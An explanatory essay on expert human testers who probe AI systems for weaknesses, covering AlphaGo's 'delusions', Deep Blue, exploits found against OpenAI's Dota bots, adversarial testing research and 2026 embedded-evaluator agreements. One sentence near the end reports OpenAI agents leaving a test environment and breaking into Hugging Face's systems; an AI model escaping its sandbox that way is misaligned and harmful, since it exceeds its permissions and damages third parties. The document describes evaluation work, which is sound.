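# Expert human testers on the staff of AI projects: finding weaknesses by hand, from AlphaGo to language models

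## What an embedded tester does that a test suite does not

An embedded tester is a skilled person who works with an AI project for weeks or months, as an employee, contractor or adviser, to find where its system fails. The best-known case is Fan Hui, a professional player of the board game Go, who worked with the London company DeepMind on its Go program, AlphaGo. He advised the team and played against the program for months before March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

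Teams usually check a machine-learning system without an expert tester. They set aside cases that the system has not trained on, run it on them and calculate a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) also describes adversarial testing, in which an attacker deliberately searches for inputs or situations that make the system fail, instead of sampling typical ones. For language models and other deployed systems, this is usually called red teaming, whether people or machines do the work.

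### Average case and worst case

A Go program might win 99 of every 100 games against ordinary opponents but lose every game in which the opponent steers to one rare kind of position, which comes up by itself once in 1,000 ordinary games. Its average-case performance, or how well it does over typical inputs, is a win rate of 99 per cent. Its worst-case performance, or how well it does on the inputs that are hardest for it, including those an opponent chooses on purpose, is a win rate of zero, because the opponent can steer every game to the rare position.

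A weakness that appears in one game in a thousand can survive a lot of testing. A test of 300 ordinary games has a 74 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 300) of never reaching the rare position. If the position does appear, it adds one loss to the three or so that the team already expected. A perfect repair would raise the win rate from 99.0 to 99.1 per cent, which nobody could detect in 300 games. A team that judged its work by win rate alone would have almost no reason to make the repair, and might well discard it if it lowered the win rate by half a point elsewhere.

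How much this matters depends on the stakes. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish settings where no single action is catastrophic, so good average performance is enough, from settings where one failure could be catastrophic, so the worst case matters. For the high-stakes settings they propose adversarial training, which means training the system further on situations in which testers made it fail. Leike and colleagues, who suggest training other programs to hunt for weaknesses and compare them to red teams in computer security, warn that reviewing the failures and adding them to the training data might require more data than is practical for a project.

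A weakness is a class of situations in which a system fails repeatedly, rather than a single mistake. An exploit is a repeatable way to bring about a weakness and profit from it. A weakness may have no exploit. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) describes a search for positions in which leading Go programs blunder and ordinary human players would do better. By adding a couple of chosen moves to the board, the search found such positions in at least 58 per cent of the games selected. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues object that no real opponent could do this, since it amounts to dictating a move to the program, and a player with that power could make the program resign. The objection seems right about winning games, but the blunders are still real, and a tester who saw one would want to know whether some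 legal sequence of moves leads to that position.

### Who chooses the next test

A project has four ways to look for failures besides using an embedded tester. They differ mainly in who or what chooses the next attempt, and in what that person or program has learned from the last one.

| | Who chooses the next test | What the last result changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | Whoever wrote the list, before testing began | Nothing |
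| Automated adversary: a program trained or written to find failures in another system | The program, following its search or training rule | The program's estimate of where failures lie, if its design allows updates |
| Outside tester: a person or body that tests the system without belonging to the team that builds it | The tester, within the time and access that the developer grants | The tester's next attempt; the builders learn of it from a report |
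| Public contest | Each entrant, often for only a game or two | That entrant's next attempt, and other people's if the games are public |
| Embedded tester | The tester, from day to day | The tester's picture of the system and, through the team, the system itself |

A tester who doesn't learn from earlier results needs many tests to find a rare failure. If a system fails with probability *p* on each test, the chance that *N* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so a team that wants to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one failure needs about 3/*p* tests. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and the median agent fell once in about 110,000 random trials. By the formula, a team would need some 330,000 trials to be 95 per cent sure of seeing that agent fall, more than its entire training had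 used. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions by random testing, but 36 never failed during the evaluation, so the results could not show which of those was best.

Uesato and colleagues also tried keeping a list of the situations in which the system failed during training and rerunning them, most recent first. For the median humanoid, the number of trials needed to find a failure dropped to about 10,000. For one of the five agents, though, the list turned up no failures, because the agent had learned to cope with those starting postures but still fell from others. Any test suite built from old failures can miss remaining weaknesses in this way once the team trains the system to pass it.

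Their automated adversary did far better. They trained a second network to predict failure, using records from earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. The adversary then drew a batch of random starting postures, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The median humanoid now fell after 33 trials. On a simulated driving task, the adversary reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of 198. No person is going to match it on tasks like these, but the method relies on special conditions. The simulator detects each failure automatically, the starting postures come from a known distribution, and the final agent has to fail in ways that resemble the failures of its weaker earlier versions. The paper concedes that the method is insufficient when the final agent fails in other ways.

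Uesato and colleagues also note that adversarial testing normally needs either expert knowledge of the domain or a dense signal, a score that shows how close each attempt came to success. An embedded tester brings the expert knowledge and can supply some of the signal. A program that counts results gets one bit of information from a lost game. A strong player who loses may have noticed that the system misjudged the same corner for twenty moves, and can go back to that corner in the next game. Using what was noticed in one game to test the system in the next is probably the main thing a person adds, so the tester needs to play more than one game.

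That only works if the system doesn't change during testing, so testers work on a frozen copy. Otherwise, if a trick works on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the tester can't tell whether it was a fluke or the program had changed.

The tester also needs to aim for yield, the chance that one attempt exposes a weakness *not already known*. Uesato and colleagues point out that if the goal is only to find a failure in the fewest attempts, the best adversary runs the single most dangerous case repeatedly. After the first success, its yield is zero. A human tester can fall into the same habit, since it is more pleasant to win again with a trick that works than to lose while looking for a new one.

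In public contests the system faces better opponents, but each has little time with it. Around New Year 2017, a stronger version of AlphaGo played 60 fast games online under the name Master and won them all. Its opponents included at least 30 professionals, so they played at most two games each on average, which gave them little chance to learn the program's habits. An outside tester may have more time and, unlike an employee, is independent of the project, but usually sees less of the system's workings and cannot walk over to the engineers and ask about them.

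### Go, and how a program plays it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture an enemy stone, or a connected group of them, by filling every empty point next to it. Captured stones are taken off the board. A group that securely encloses two separate empty points is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group that cannot escape capture is dead, and players usually leave it on the board because capturing it would waste moves.

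A game of Go ends when both players pass. The player who controls more of the board wins, and this includes territory, the empty points surrounded by that player's stones. Before counting, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which many computer programs use, have no such step. Every stone still on the board counts as alive, so a player who leaves a few of the opponent's dead stones uncaptured can lose the territory around them.

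Since the early days of computer chess, game programs have combined a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which scores how good each position is (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). In programs like AlphaGo, neural networks guide both. One network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position, to suggest which moves to consider. Another network (in later programs, a second output of the same network) gives the win-rate estimate, which is the program's estimate of its chance of winning from that position.

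The search combines the move ratings with the win-rate estimates. It follows a promising line of moves to a position it has not yet examined, adds the win-rate estimate there to the running averages for the moves that led to it, and starts again from the current position. Strong programs may do this thousands of times before each move. Moves that the network rates as unlikely get few or no visits.

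Older chess programs tried every reply, because a harmless-looking move can hide a deep attack. The newer method, Monte Carlo tree search, leaves some moves out by design. Plaat recalls that researchers trained in the old method were upset when the new one turned out to work much better in Go. However, the program can miss a good reply if the network doesn't propose it.

The networks learn from games. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts from a database of around 30 million moves, then improved through self-play, which means playing against versions of itself. KataGo, an open-source program stronger than AlphaGo, relies on self-play, using search to pick its moves. Training then adjusts the network so that its proposed moves are closer to those the search chose and its win-rate estimates are closer to the actual results. The improved network plays the next batch of games.

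### Why self-play leaves gaps

There is a reasonable argument that self-play should remove weaknesses without anyone's help, because the opponent is always as strong as the program and always trying to win. If an easy trick beats the current version, the next version will tend to find it, win with it and then learn to stop it. In theory, as Wang and colleagues explain, certain idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like Go means a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. A strategy's exploitability, which is zero at equilibrium, is how much more the best possible opponent would gain against it than against perfect play.

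Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, and self-play trains only on the small fraction that the program's own play reaches. Both sides in those games use the same network and share its errors. Suppose the network wrongly rates some kind of group as safe. Neither side then attacks such groups, so the program keeps building them and never loses a game that would correct the error. More self-play may therefore not help much. An outside opponent, human or machine, doesn't share the error and might attack the group simply because it looks weak.

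Very strong programs can still have this problem. In rock-paper-scissors each choice beats one rival and loses to another, and self-play can go round that circle for ever. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become less circular as skill increases, so that among top players the stronger one wins. But Wang and colleagues found a circle at the top: they trained an adversary that wins more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet most amateurs can beat that adversary. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, later beat KataGo himself, as Gleave, McLean and colleagues recount in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). Adversarial training has since stopped the original attack, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), but new attacks still get through, though finding them takes more computing.

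## AlphaGo's resident opponent, October 2015 to March 2016

When DeepMind invited Fan Hui to its London office in autumn 2015, he was the European champion and a 2-dan professional, well below Lee Sedol's 9-dan, the highest rank in Go. Aja Huang, AlphaGo's lead programmer, had noticed him at a tournament in Dublin, where Fan stayed in the night before to prepare for his games while the top Korean players went out drinking. Huang told this story at a Go congress in July 2016, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Huge Audience Turns Out for AlphaGo Keynote at U.S. Go Congress* (2016). Fan told the same audience that he had almost mistaken the invitation for spam.

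### Ten games in October

Fan expected to win easily. In Greg Kohs's documentary *AlphaGo* (2017), Fan recalls that he made a mistake in the first game and lost, changed his style for the second and lost again, and ended up losing all five games. At one point he left the office alone for about an hour, and he says in the film that he no longer understood himself.

They also played five informal games at a faster pace, and Fan won two of them, according to the *Nature* paper by David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, and colleagues (2016). The sample is too small to tell whether the program was weaker at speed. If two losses fell at random among ten games, both would land in the informal five about 22 per cent of the time. Fan's two wins do show that a 2-dan professional could sometimes beat this version, which people can miss when they quote only the 5–0 score from the formal games.

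### The "big weakness"

DeepMind then arranged the match with Lee for March 2016 and asked Fan to come back as an adviser. The program still had embarrassing failures. In the film, a team member says that in an evaluation match the week before, AlphaGo won one game and lost the other in a way that would have made the team look "extremely foolish" in public.

Wired reported in May 2016 that Fan played hundreds of games against AlphaGo over about five months. He says in the film that he played morning and afternoon to learn the program's strengths and possible weaknesses, and that he found a "big weakness". He doesn't describe it, and the film doesn't show any positions from those games.

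In the film, Silver says more generally that AlphaGo understood most positions extremely well but some very poorly, and that the team found it hard to predict when a game would reach one of the latter. In those positions, the program could be "completely delusional" about which groups lived, treating a dead group as alive or a living one as dead, and could plan the rest of the game around the error.

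The team called these episodes delusions. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 (episode *David Silver*), Silver said that AlphaGo had a delusion in about one in five games, and that it would last for tens of moves. Search probably failed to correct delusions quickly because it relied on the same network. If the network misjudges a group, it is likely to misjudge it in most positions a few moves ahead too, so averaging the win-rate estimates for those positions preserves the error.

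Before the match, each member of the team held up a finger for every game they expected AlphaGo to win. Silver held up four, and he says he based this purely on the one-in-five figure. If AlphaGo lost every game in which it had a delusion and won all the others, it would have had a 33 per cent chance of winning all five games, a 41 per cent chance of losing exactly one, and about a 6 per cent chance of losing three or more, and therefore the match. This calculation assumes that delusions occur at random. If Lee learned how to cause one, he could do so in every remaining game, and the average would be of little use to the team.

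At a rate of one game in five, a run of 15 games would have contained at least one delusion about 96 per cent of the time. The team probably still needed a professional to recognise them, because self-play would not expose a misjudgement that both sides shared, and the win-rate estimate came from the network that was wrong. A strong player can see that a group is dead while the program goes on defending it. On the podcast, Silver doesn't explain how the team arrived at its one-in-five figure or mention Fan's testing, so it's unclear how much of the discovery was Fan's.

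### Out of time

Fan says in the film that everybody on the team worked on the problem but that it was difficult to fix quickly. In another scene, a team member suggests following up Huang's work on local search, using it to generate a new set of training data and training for longer. He drops the idea as he describes it, because there is no time left.

The team was preparing a new version, number 18, and meant to use it only if it was a significant improvement. But tests of this version had gone wrong, and rerunning them put the evaluation about a day behind. The team had reached the agreed date for freezing the code, after which they would make no more changes before the match. In the film, one team member says that delusions are "still a realistic possibility", and another says that some weaknesses will probably not be fully fixed.

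The freeze was defensible, because a late repair might have broken something else and the team could barely finish testing the changes it had already made. But it meant the team went to Seoul knowing about a kind of failure it could not predict or prevent.

Version 18, which played Lee, was much stronger than version 13, which had played Fan in October. Go players measure gaps in strength in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. According to Andy Okun, reporting on a talk Silver gave in China in May 2017, version 18 could give the earlier version three stones. Silver warned that handicaps between programs might not carry over to games against people. Even so, the delusions remained after a large gain in average-case performance.

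The order of these events is less certain than the events themselves, because a film-maker arranges scenes to tell a story. A reviewer in MIT Technology Review pointed out that one scene, in which the team loads version 18 onto a laptop for the flight to Seoul, was staged. AlphaGo had needed 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips for the match against Fan, far more than a laptop has.

### Game 4

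AlphaGo won the first three games. Lee was also looking for weaknesses. When he was losing game 3, he built a double ko, in which two repeating fights over the same stones go on at once. Silver says on the podcast that no Go program had ever handled these correctly and that the team didn't know whether AlphaGo would. AlphaGo handled it perfectly.

Lee played White in game 4, on 13 March. He took secure territory early, let AlphaGo build a large framework of black stones in the centre, and then invaded it. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, told the American Go journalist Chris Garlock that Lee had been trying this strategy since game 2 and that it had finally worked.

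The turning point of the invasion was move 78, when Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79, according to Google's running report on the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). ZME Science (2016) relayed tweets in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, also put the error at move 79 but said that AlphaGo had rated its position as good until about move 87. The program then made several moves that the commentators could not explain, and it resigned after move 180.

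Afterwards the team looked up the probability that AlphaGo's network had given to Lee's wedge. In the film, someone reads it out as 0.007 per cent, or about one in 14,000. A search that concentrates on likely moves would have done little analysis of this one, which explains why AlphaGo had not anticipated it. But the low probability doesn't explain AlphaGo's mistake at move 79, because the wedge was already on the board when it chose the wrong reply.

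Silver cancelled the team's activities for the next day, and they looked for bugs instead, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025).

In his public statement after the game, which beSUCCESS printed in full, he said that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone". People often quote this remark in favour of outside opponents. He added that the team needed a creative genius to help it learn more. Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) recounts that Hassabis similarly told reporters the loss would help to identify weaknesses that the team needed to address.

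Silver said that internal testing made weaknesses hard to find, but his own team had found some. It had a name for AlphaGo's delusions, an estimate of how often they occurred, and a report of a big weakness from a professional player. It had not found the particular sequence that Lee, a stronger opponent than that professional and one with a reason to win, played under match conditions in his fourth game.

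### Was it the weakness that Fan had found?

The public evidence doesn't establish that Fan warned DeepMind about the same weakness that Lee later exploited. Nobody in the film says that the two weaknesses were the same, and neither does Silver in his podcast interview.

There is some reason to think that the weakness Fan found was related to AlphaGo's error in game 4. Silver counts that error as a delusion, and the film moves directly from Fan's discovery to Silver's description of delusions. But "delusion" covers any persistent misjudgement of a position, and two delusions might have nothing else in common. One could involve a race between two groups in a corner and the other an invasion of the centre. Settling this would require comparing the positions Fan reported with the board at move 78 of game 4, and DeepMind has not published Fan's positions.

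### The repair

On 29 June 2016 Huang gave a lecture at a conference on computer games in Leiden. Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) confirms the date and place but doesn't mention the repair to AlphaGo, so the details come from Go players who discussed the talk online. A poster called wineandgolover passed on the news second-hand in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, and another, yoyoma, took notes on the video of the talk.

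According to those notes, Huang's slide on game 4 listed possible causes, each with a question mark. The correct answer might have been too deep in the search for the program to reach, a problem programmers call the horizon effect. Or the network that estimates the chance of winning might have been wrong, perhaps because its training data held too few similar positions. According to the slide, the latest version had nonetheless fixed the problem, and Huang said that this version played correctly after Lee's 78th move.

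About three and a half months after the loss, the program passed the test it had failed, but DeepMind still had no settled explanation of the failure. The poster guessed that the team had mostly just trained the program for longer. The evidence for the repair is also thin, since it consists of one position. An audience member in Leiden asked how many similar weaknesses remained in the network, but the notes don't give Huang's answer.

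Silver later described a broader test in an interview with Communications of the ACM, *Playing With, and Against, Computers*. He said the team started with 100 positions that had produced delusions. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned entirely from self-play and evaluated all 100 correctly by the end of its training, without special training on them. When the team restarted training from new random settings, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order.

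Silver concludes that a learning system will correct its own errors if it gets enough practice. The evidence for this is good on these 100 positions. But a test set built from old failures could miss new delusions, and later attacks on other Go programs trained by self-play suggest that this is a real concern.

### Two things Fan could read

No one has described the big weakness, so the best public evidence of what Fan learned from months of playing the same program is his notes on the match with Lee.

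The first case is from game 1. Fan had come to believe that AlphaGo played safe once its estimated chance of winning passed about 70 per cent, taking fewer risks and giving up chances to extend its lead. After a long fight on the left side of the board, Lee left the room to smoke, and AlphaGo's play changed. At move 80 Fan wrote "Statement of victory!" in his notebook. He then looked up AlphaGo's estimate, which was 74 per cent, according to Quartz.

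The order matters because Fan judged the program's estimate from its move before he checked the number. This is still only one example, and he chose it himself for a commentary on a game that AlphaGo had won. Okun reports that professionals also noticed AlphaGo's slow play when ahead, and that in 2017 they thought it might distort the handicap measurements between versions.

A team member explains in the film that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. When it is well ahead, many moves win almost equally often, so this objective barely favours the one that gains the most points. As the lead grows, more of its moves look lazy to a human player. Fan began to notice this at roughly 70 per cent, but the program probably has no switch at that threshold.

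A tester who didn't know that AlphaGo plays safe when it evaluates itself as ahead might report every slack move as a blunder and waste the engineers' time. The habit could also help a tester find positions that AlphaGo evaluates wrongly. If it starts to play safe when a strong player thinks it is losing, either the player's judgment or the program's evaluation is wrong, and the position is worth recording.

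The second case is from game 5, on 15 March, when Lee played Black. In a fight that began around move 48, AlphaGo seemed to be doing well. Then it made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that left a group of its own stones dead. Redmond thought move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. Silver recalls on the podcast that the team was convinced the program was having another delusion, and realised only in the last few moves that it was not.

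Fan reached a different verdict in *Game 5*, a commentary he wrote for DeepMind after the match. He found in the program's data that the win-rate estimate had barely changed when the group died, and concluded that AlphaGo was not confused as it had been in game 4. The exchange was foolish by human standards, and the program may have missed a chance to settle the game early, but losing the stones did little harm to its position.

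| Point in game 5 | AlphaGo's win-rate estimate | What had happened, in Fan's account |
|---|---|---|
| Move 26 | 56% | AlphaGo had protected a corner in the opening |
| Moves 58–59 | Barely changed | AlphaGo's group died |
| Move 68 | Above 70% | AlphaGo had made a large profit at the bottom of the board |
| Move 80 | 76% | Lee had turned back to make a group safe |
| Move 90 | 84% | Lee had failed to reduce AlphaGo's influence |
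| Move 106 | 86% | AlphaGo had protected another corner |
| Move 144 | 92% | Lee's invasion had lived but strengthened AlphaGo outside |

Fan needed to understand the position as well as the estimate, because a steady estimate did not rule out a mistake. In game 4, too, AlphaGo's estimate had stayed favorable for several moves after its mistake, and a program that misjudged its dead group as alive would also show no loss. Fan could point to what AlphaGo had gained in return for the dead stones. Its next move, 60, would have failed earlier in the game because Lee had a good answer. That answer no longer worked, since AlphaGo could bring the dead stones back to life in the critical line. The estimate then rose through the rest of the game, and Lee resigned at move 280.

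Fan wrote this with hindsight. In the film, a speaker who appears to be Fan recalls wondering during the game whether the weakness had come back. So his months of experience with AlphaGo let him tell a real weakness from a false alarm only afterwards, when he had the data.

Silver also concluded from game 5 that designers must trust a system once its judgement exceeds their own. Commentators saw AlphaGo make strange moves both in that game and in game 4, two days earlier. Most of the strange moves in game 5 were good enough, but those in game 4 were bad, so always trusting or always distrusting the system would have been a mistake in one of the games.

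### Opponent, adviser, referee, commentator

Fan had four successive roles, which accounts of the case often conflate. In October 2015 he was an opponent, playing to win. From his return until the match he was an adviser, which is when he worked as an embedded tester. In Seoul he was the match referee, or "the judge", as he puts it in the film. After the match he wrote commentaries on the games for DeepMind, with analysis from two other professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang.

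He kept working with DeepMind after that. Koshkina (2016) reports in *Fan Hui 2P* that he spoke on the company's behalf at the European Go Congress in July 2016, and Quartz reported that he was still playing AlphaGo nearly every day a year after their first match. When Silver later took questions online about AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, he passed one about a famous Go problem to Fan.

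Fan refereed the match after spending months helping DeepMind prepare for it, an apparent conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that this affected a game, and a Go referee has few judgement calls to make, but a team that wanted an indisputable result would probably choose somebody else. DeepMind also published the commentary, which raises a similar concern because it is the most detailed public record of how Fan interpreted the program's play.

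DeepMind has not published what it paid Fan, what his contract allowed him to say or what he recorded during testing. Without the test records, nobody outside the company can tell how many weaknesses he found or when he found them. Hundreds of games led to one reported big weakness, but he may have reported smaller ones that nobody has mentioned since. Outsiders also can't tell whether version 18 still had the big weakness when it played Lee.

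## Choosing the tester and the terms of the work

DeepMind found Fan Hui because its lead programmer had noticed him at a tournament. Other projects have chosen their testers more deliberately. They had to decide how strong a tester they needed, whether one expert was better than a crowd, who should employ the tester, and for how long.

### How strong the tester must be

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. In *The Last Human Champion*, Chabris describes the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin as the team's full-time chess consultant during the first match and the two months before it. After the loss, IBM hired him full-time from August 1996 to test the machine and develop its chess knowledge, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*.

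Benjamin was a much weaker player than Kasparov, but his games exposed faults. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Blue, wrote in a 2002 paper that they had expanded its evaluation function from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Some additions dealt with problems seen in the 1996 match, and others with problems from test games against Benjamin. He was available for nine months, whereas the match against Kasparov had given them six games to learn from. IBM also redesigned the chess chip in that time, so we can't tell from the result of the rematch how much his testing contributed.

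Benjamin, with help from three other grandmasters, also did most of the work on the opening book, the machine's stored list of first moves. This was a sensible use of a grandmaster, but it made him a worse tester of the openings, because he would be attacking his own choices.

OpenAI changed testers as its system improved. In 2017 it trained a bot to play one-against-one games of Dota 2, a video game normally played in teams of five. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), 15 per cent of players have a matchmaking rating below 1,500, 58 per cent are below 3,000 and 99.99 per cent are below 7,500.

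| Date in 2017 | Tester | Rating | How the bot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tester | 1,500 | The tester said he was improving faster than the bot |
| Early June | The same tester | 1,500 | Beat him |
| 30 June | Tester | 3,000 | Was winning most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional tester | 7,500 | Barely got its first win |
| 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | 6,200 | Won 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt, a professional | 8,500 | Won 2–1 |
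| 7 August | CC&C, a professional | 8,900 | Won 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy, a top professional | 10,000 | Won 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, the top one-against-one player | 8,300 | Won 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi, a former world champion | 7,300 | Won 2–0 |

Replacing testers in this way makes sense because games give more information about a system's strength when either side might win. The result of such a game carries up to one bit, compared with an average of about 0.08 bits when the system wins 99 times in 100. Games against a grandmaster therefore reveal little about a program that still loses to beginners. If the program improves every week, it also soon becomes too strong for a weaker player to test, which is why the 1,500-rated tester was useful for only about a month.

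That argument is about measuring strength, but a tester's main job is to find weaknesses, and ratings were a poor guide to who would find them. Pajkatt, who had a lower rating than CC&C and Arteezy, was the only one of the six visiting professionals to win a game against the version they were brought in to play. He bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, early in the game, then baited the bot into fights that it misjudged because it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added his choice of items to the bot's training.

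Sumail lost all six of his games to the bot, but he pointed out that it had learned to cast one of its attacks from where the opponent couldn't see it, which stopped the opponent's wand from charging. The engineers hadn't known that the game worked this way. This was a strength of the bot, but a team will have trouble predicting when its system will lose if it doesn't understand why the system wins.

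The professionals' forecasts were less reliable than their observations. All three players who faced the bot on 7 August agreed that Sumail would work out how to beat it, and Arteezy thought he could. Sumail then lost 6–0 to the bot and called it unbeatable, but he won two of three games against the previous day's version. If the two versions had been equally hard for him, there was only a 1 in 12 chance that both his wins would come in those three games. The newer version was therefore probably harder, though nine games are too few to be sure.

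### One expert or many people

OpenAI set up the bot at The International, the main Dota tournament of the year, and let players try to beat it by any means they liked. They played over 1,000 games, and the successful exploits fell into three kinds:

- **Pulling creeps.** Creeps are computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy's towers. A player could repeatedly lure the bot's creeps into chasing him around the map, until the bot's undefended tower fell.
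- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made a player much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, which the player then had to turn into a second.
- **Landing early attacks.** Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 killed the bot at the start by hitting it with three to five attacks in quick succession.

The first of these hardly counts as playing Dota, which may be why the professionals, who had come to play a proper duel, didn't try it. The crowd was free to try silly things, and a project with one expert tester could get some of the same benefit by telling the expert to stop playing well.

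The visiting professionals played 27 games against the bot's current versions that week and found one exploit. The crowd found three kinds in over 1,000 games, so the professionals' rate of discovery per game was about 12 times higher. A comparison based on one discovery is weak evidence, but it suggests that a project should use its expert first and bring in the crowd when the expert has stopped finding exploits.

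OpenAI repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2019 with OpenAI Five, which played the full five-against-five game. The version it showed in public used only 17 heroes, according to OpenAI, out of more than a hundred in the game. OpenAI Five won all eight of its games against professional teams, beating OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in public and winning 2–0 in each of the three private series that Irpan (2019) lists.

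OpenAI then let anyone play OpenAI Five online for a few days in April. According to the project's own paper, by Christopher Berner and colleagues (2019), it lost 42 of 7,257 competitive games, or about 0.6 per cent. If each of the eight professional games had carried the same risk, it would have had a 95 per cent chance of winning them all, so those wins were impressive evidence of strength but revealed almost nothing about rare failures.

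The wins were also unevenly spread. GamesBeat reported that four teams won two games in a row, three won three, and one team won ten. A team winning at the average rate would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of winning ten out of 100 games. Either that team was far better than the others or it repeatedly used an exploit, and the tallies alone don't show which. The 115 players who beat OpenAI Five in competitive mode had an average solo rating of 6,500, so they were not representative of the public.

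All the human games in the public trial totaled 10.7 years of playing time, roughly what OpenAI Five generated in 12 minutes of self-play. OpenAI Five still lost some of them because of weaknesses that self-play had not removed, which is the best argument for having many human opponents.

The argument for using one expert instead of a crowd is that somebody has to explain why the system lost. A crowd produces thousands of recordings but very few explanations of what went wrong. It also can't test a system that is too dangerous or too secret to show to the public, and once an exploit works in public, anyone can copy it.

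### Employee, contractor or outsider

A tester on the staff can read the training records, ask the engineers questions and see a repair within days. But the speed of a repair depends more on being close to the engineers than on being employed. Pajkatt was a visitor, but he beat the bot on a Monday evening in front of people who could change it, and by Wednesday a new version had beaten Arteezy ten times.

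Outside testers usually get much less access. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, observed that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023, before their release, but seemed to have had no special access since. Access had improved by 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The reviewers could use five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such material is enough to check an argument but not to search for undocumented failures.

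Testers on staff want the project to succeed. Recalling Deep Blue's win in its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Benjamin told Chabris, "We were whooping it up, yelling and screaming." His enthusiasm was understandable, and it may have made him work harder to find Deep Blue's faults. But a tester who feels that way is a poor judge of whether the system is ready, and an employee who thinks it isn't may be unable to say so in public without losing their salary.

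Contractors sit awkwardly in between. They have no career in the company, but they usually hope for another contract.

A team that wants to find and repair weaknesses should probably have its tester on the staff or close to it. But if it wants to convince other people that the system is safe, a report from its own employee won't be enough, however honest the employee is.

### The promises of September 2026

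In 2026 the two largest AI start-ups said they would try to give outsiders the same access as staff. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models, with embedded independent evaluators as the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do likewise, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI was under pressure because in July a group of its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

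Despite the word "embedded", these evaluators are outside testers with desks in the company's office.

Others soon proposed what the promise should mean. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They asked that AI companies not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, that payment not depend on the findings, and that evaluators keep full editorial control. Three days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

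Anthropic acted first, and by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Negotiations had been difficult. Reuters reported that week that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a source said Anthropic had recently become more open.

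OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The first three evaluate AI models for safety risks, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. Apollo and Transluce accepted narrower terms than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
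| What they may see | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, including some training code, data and logs | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many past transcripts |
| What the company may keep back | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material it withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Anything further that Transluce requests |
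| What they may publish | Findings without prior approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | One report, on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

METR's own assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. A second assessment would test whether OpenAI's monitoring systems recognise dangerous behaviour, but it was still under discussion when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) appeared.

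Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and the work may be useful, but this arrangement makes Goodfire closer to an embedded tester than to an independent judge.

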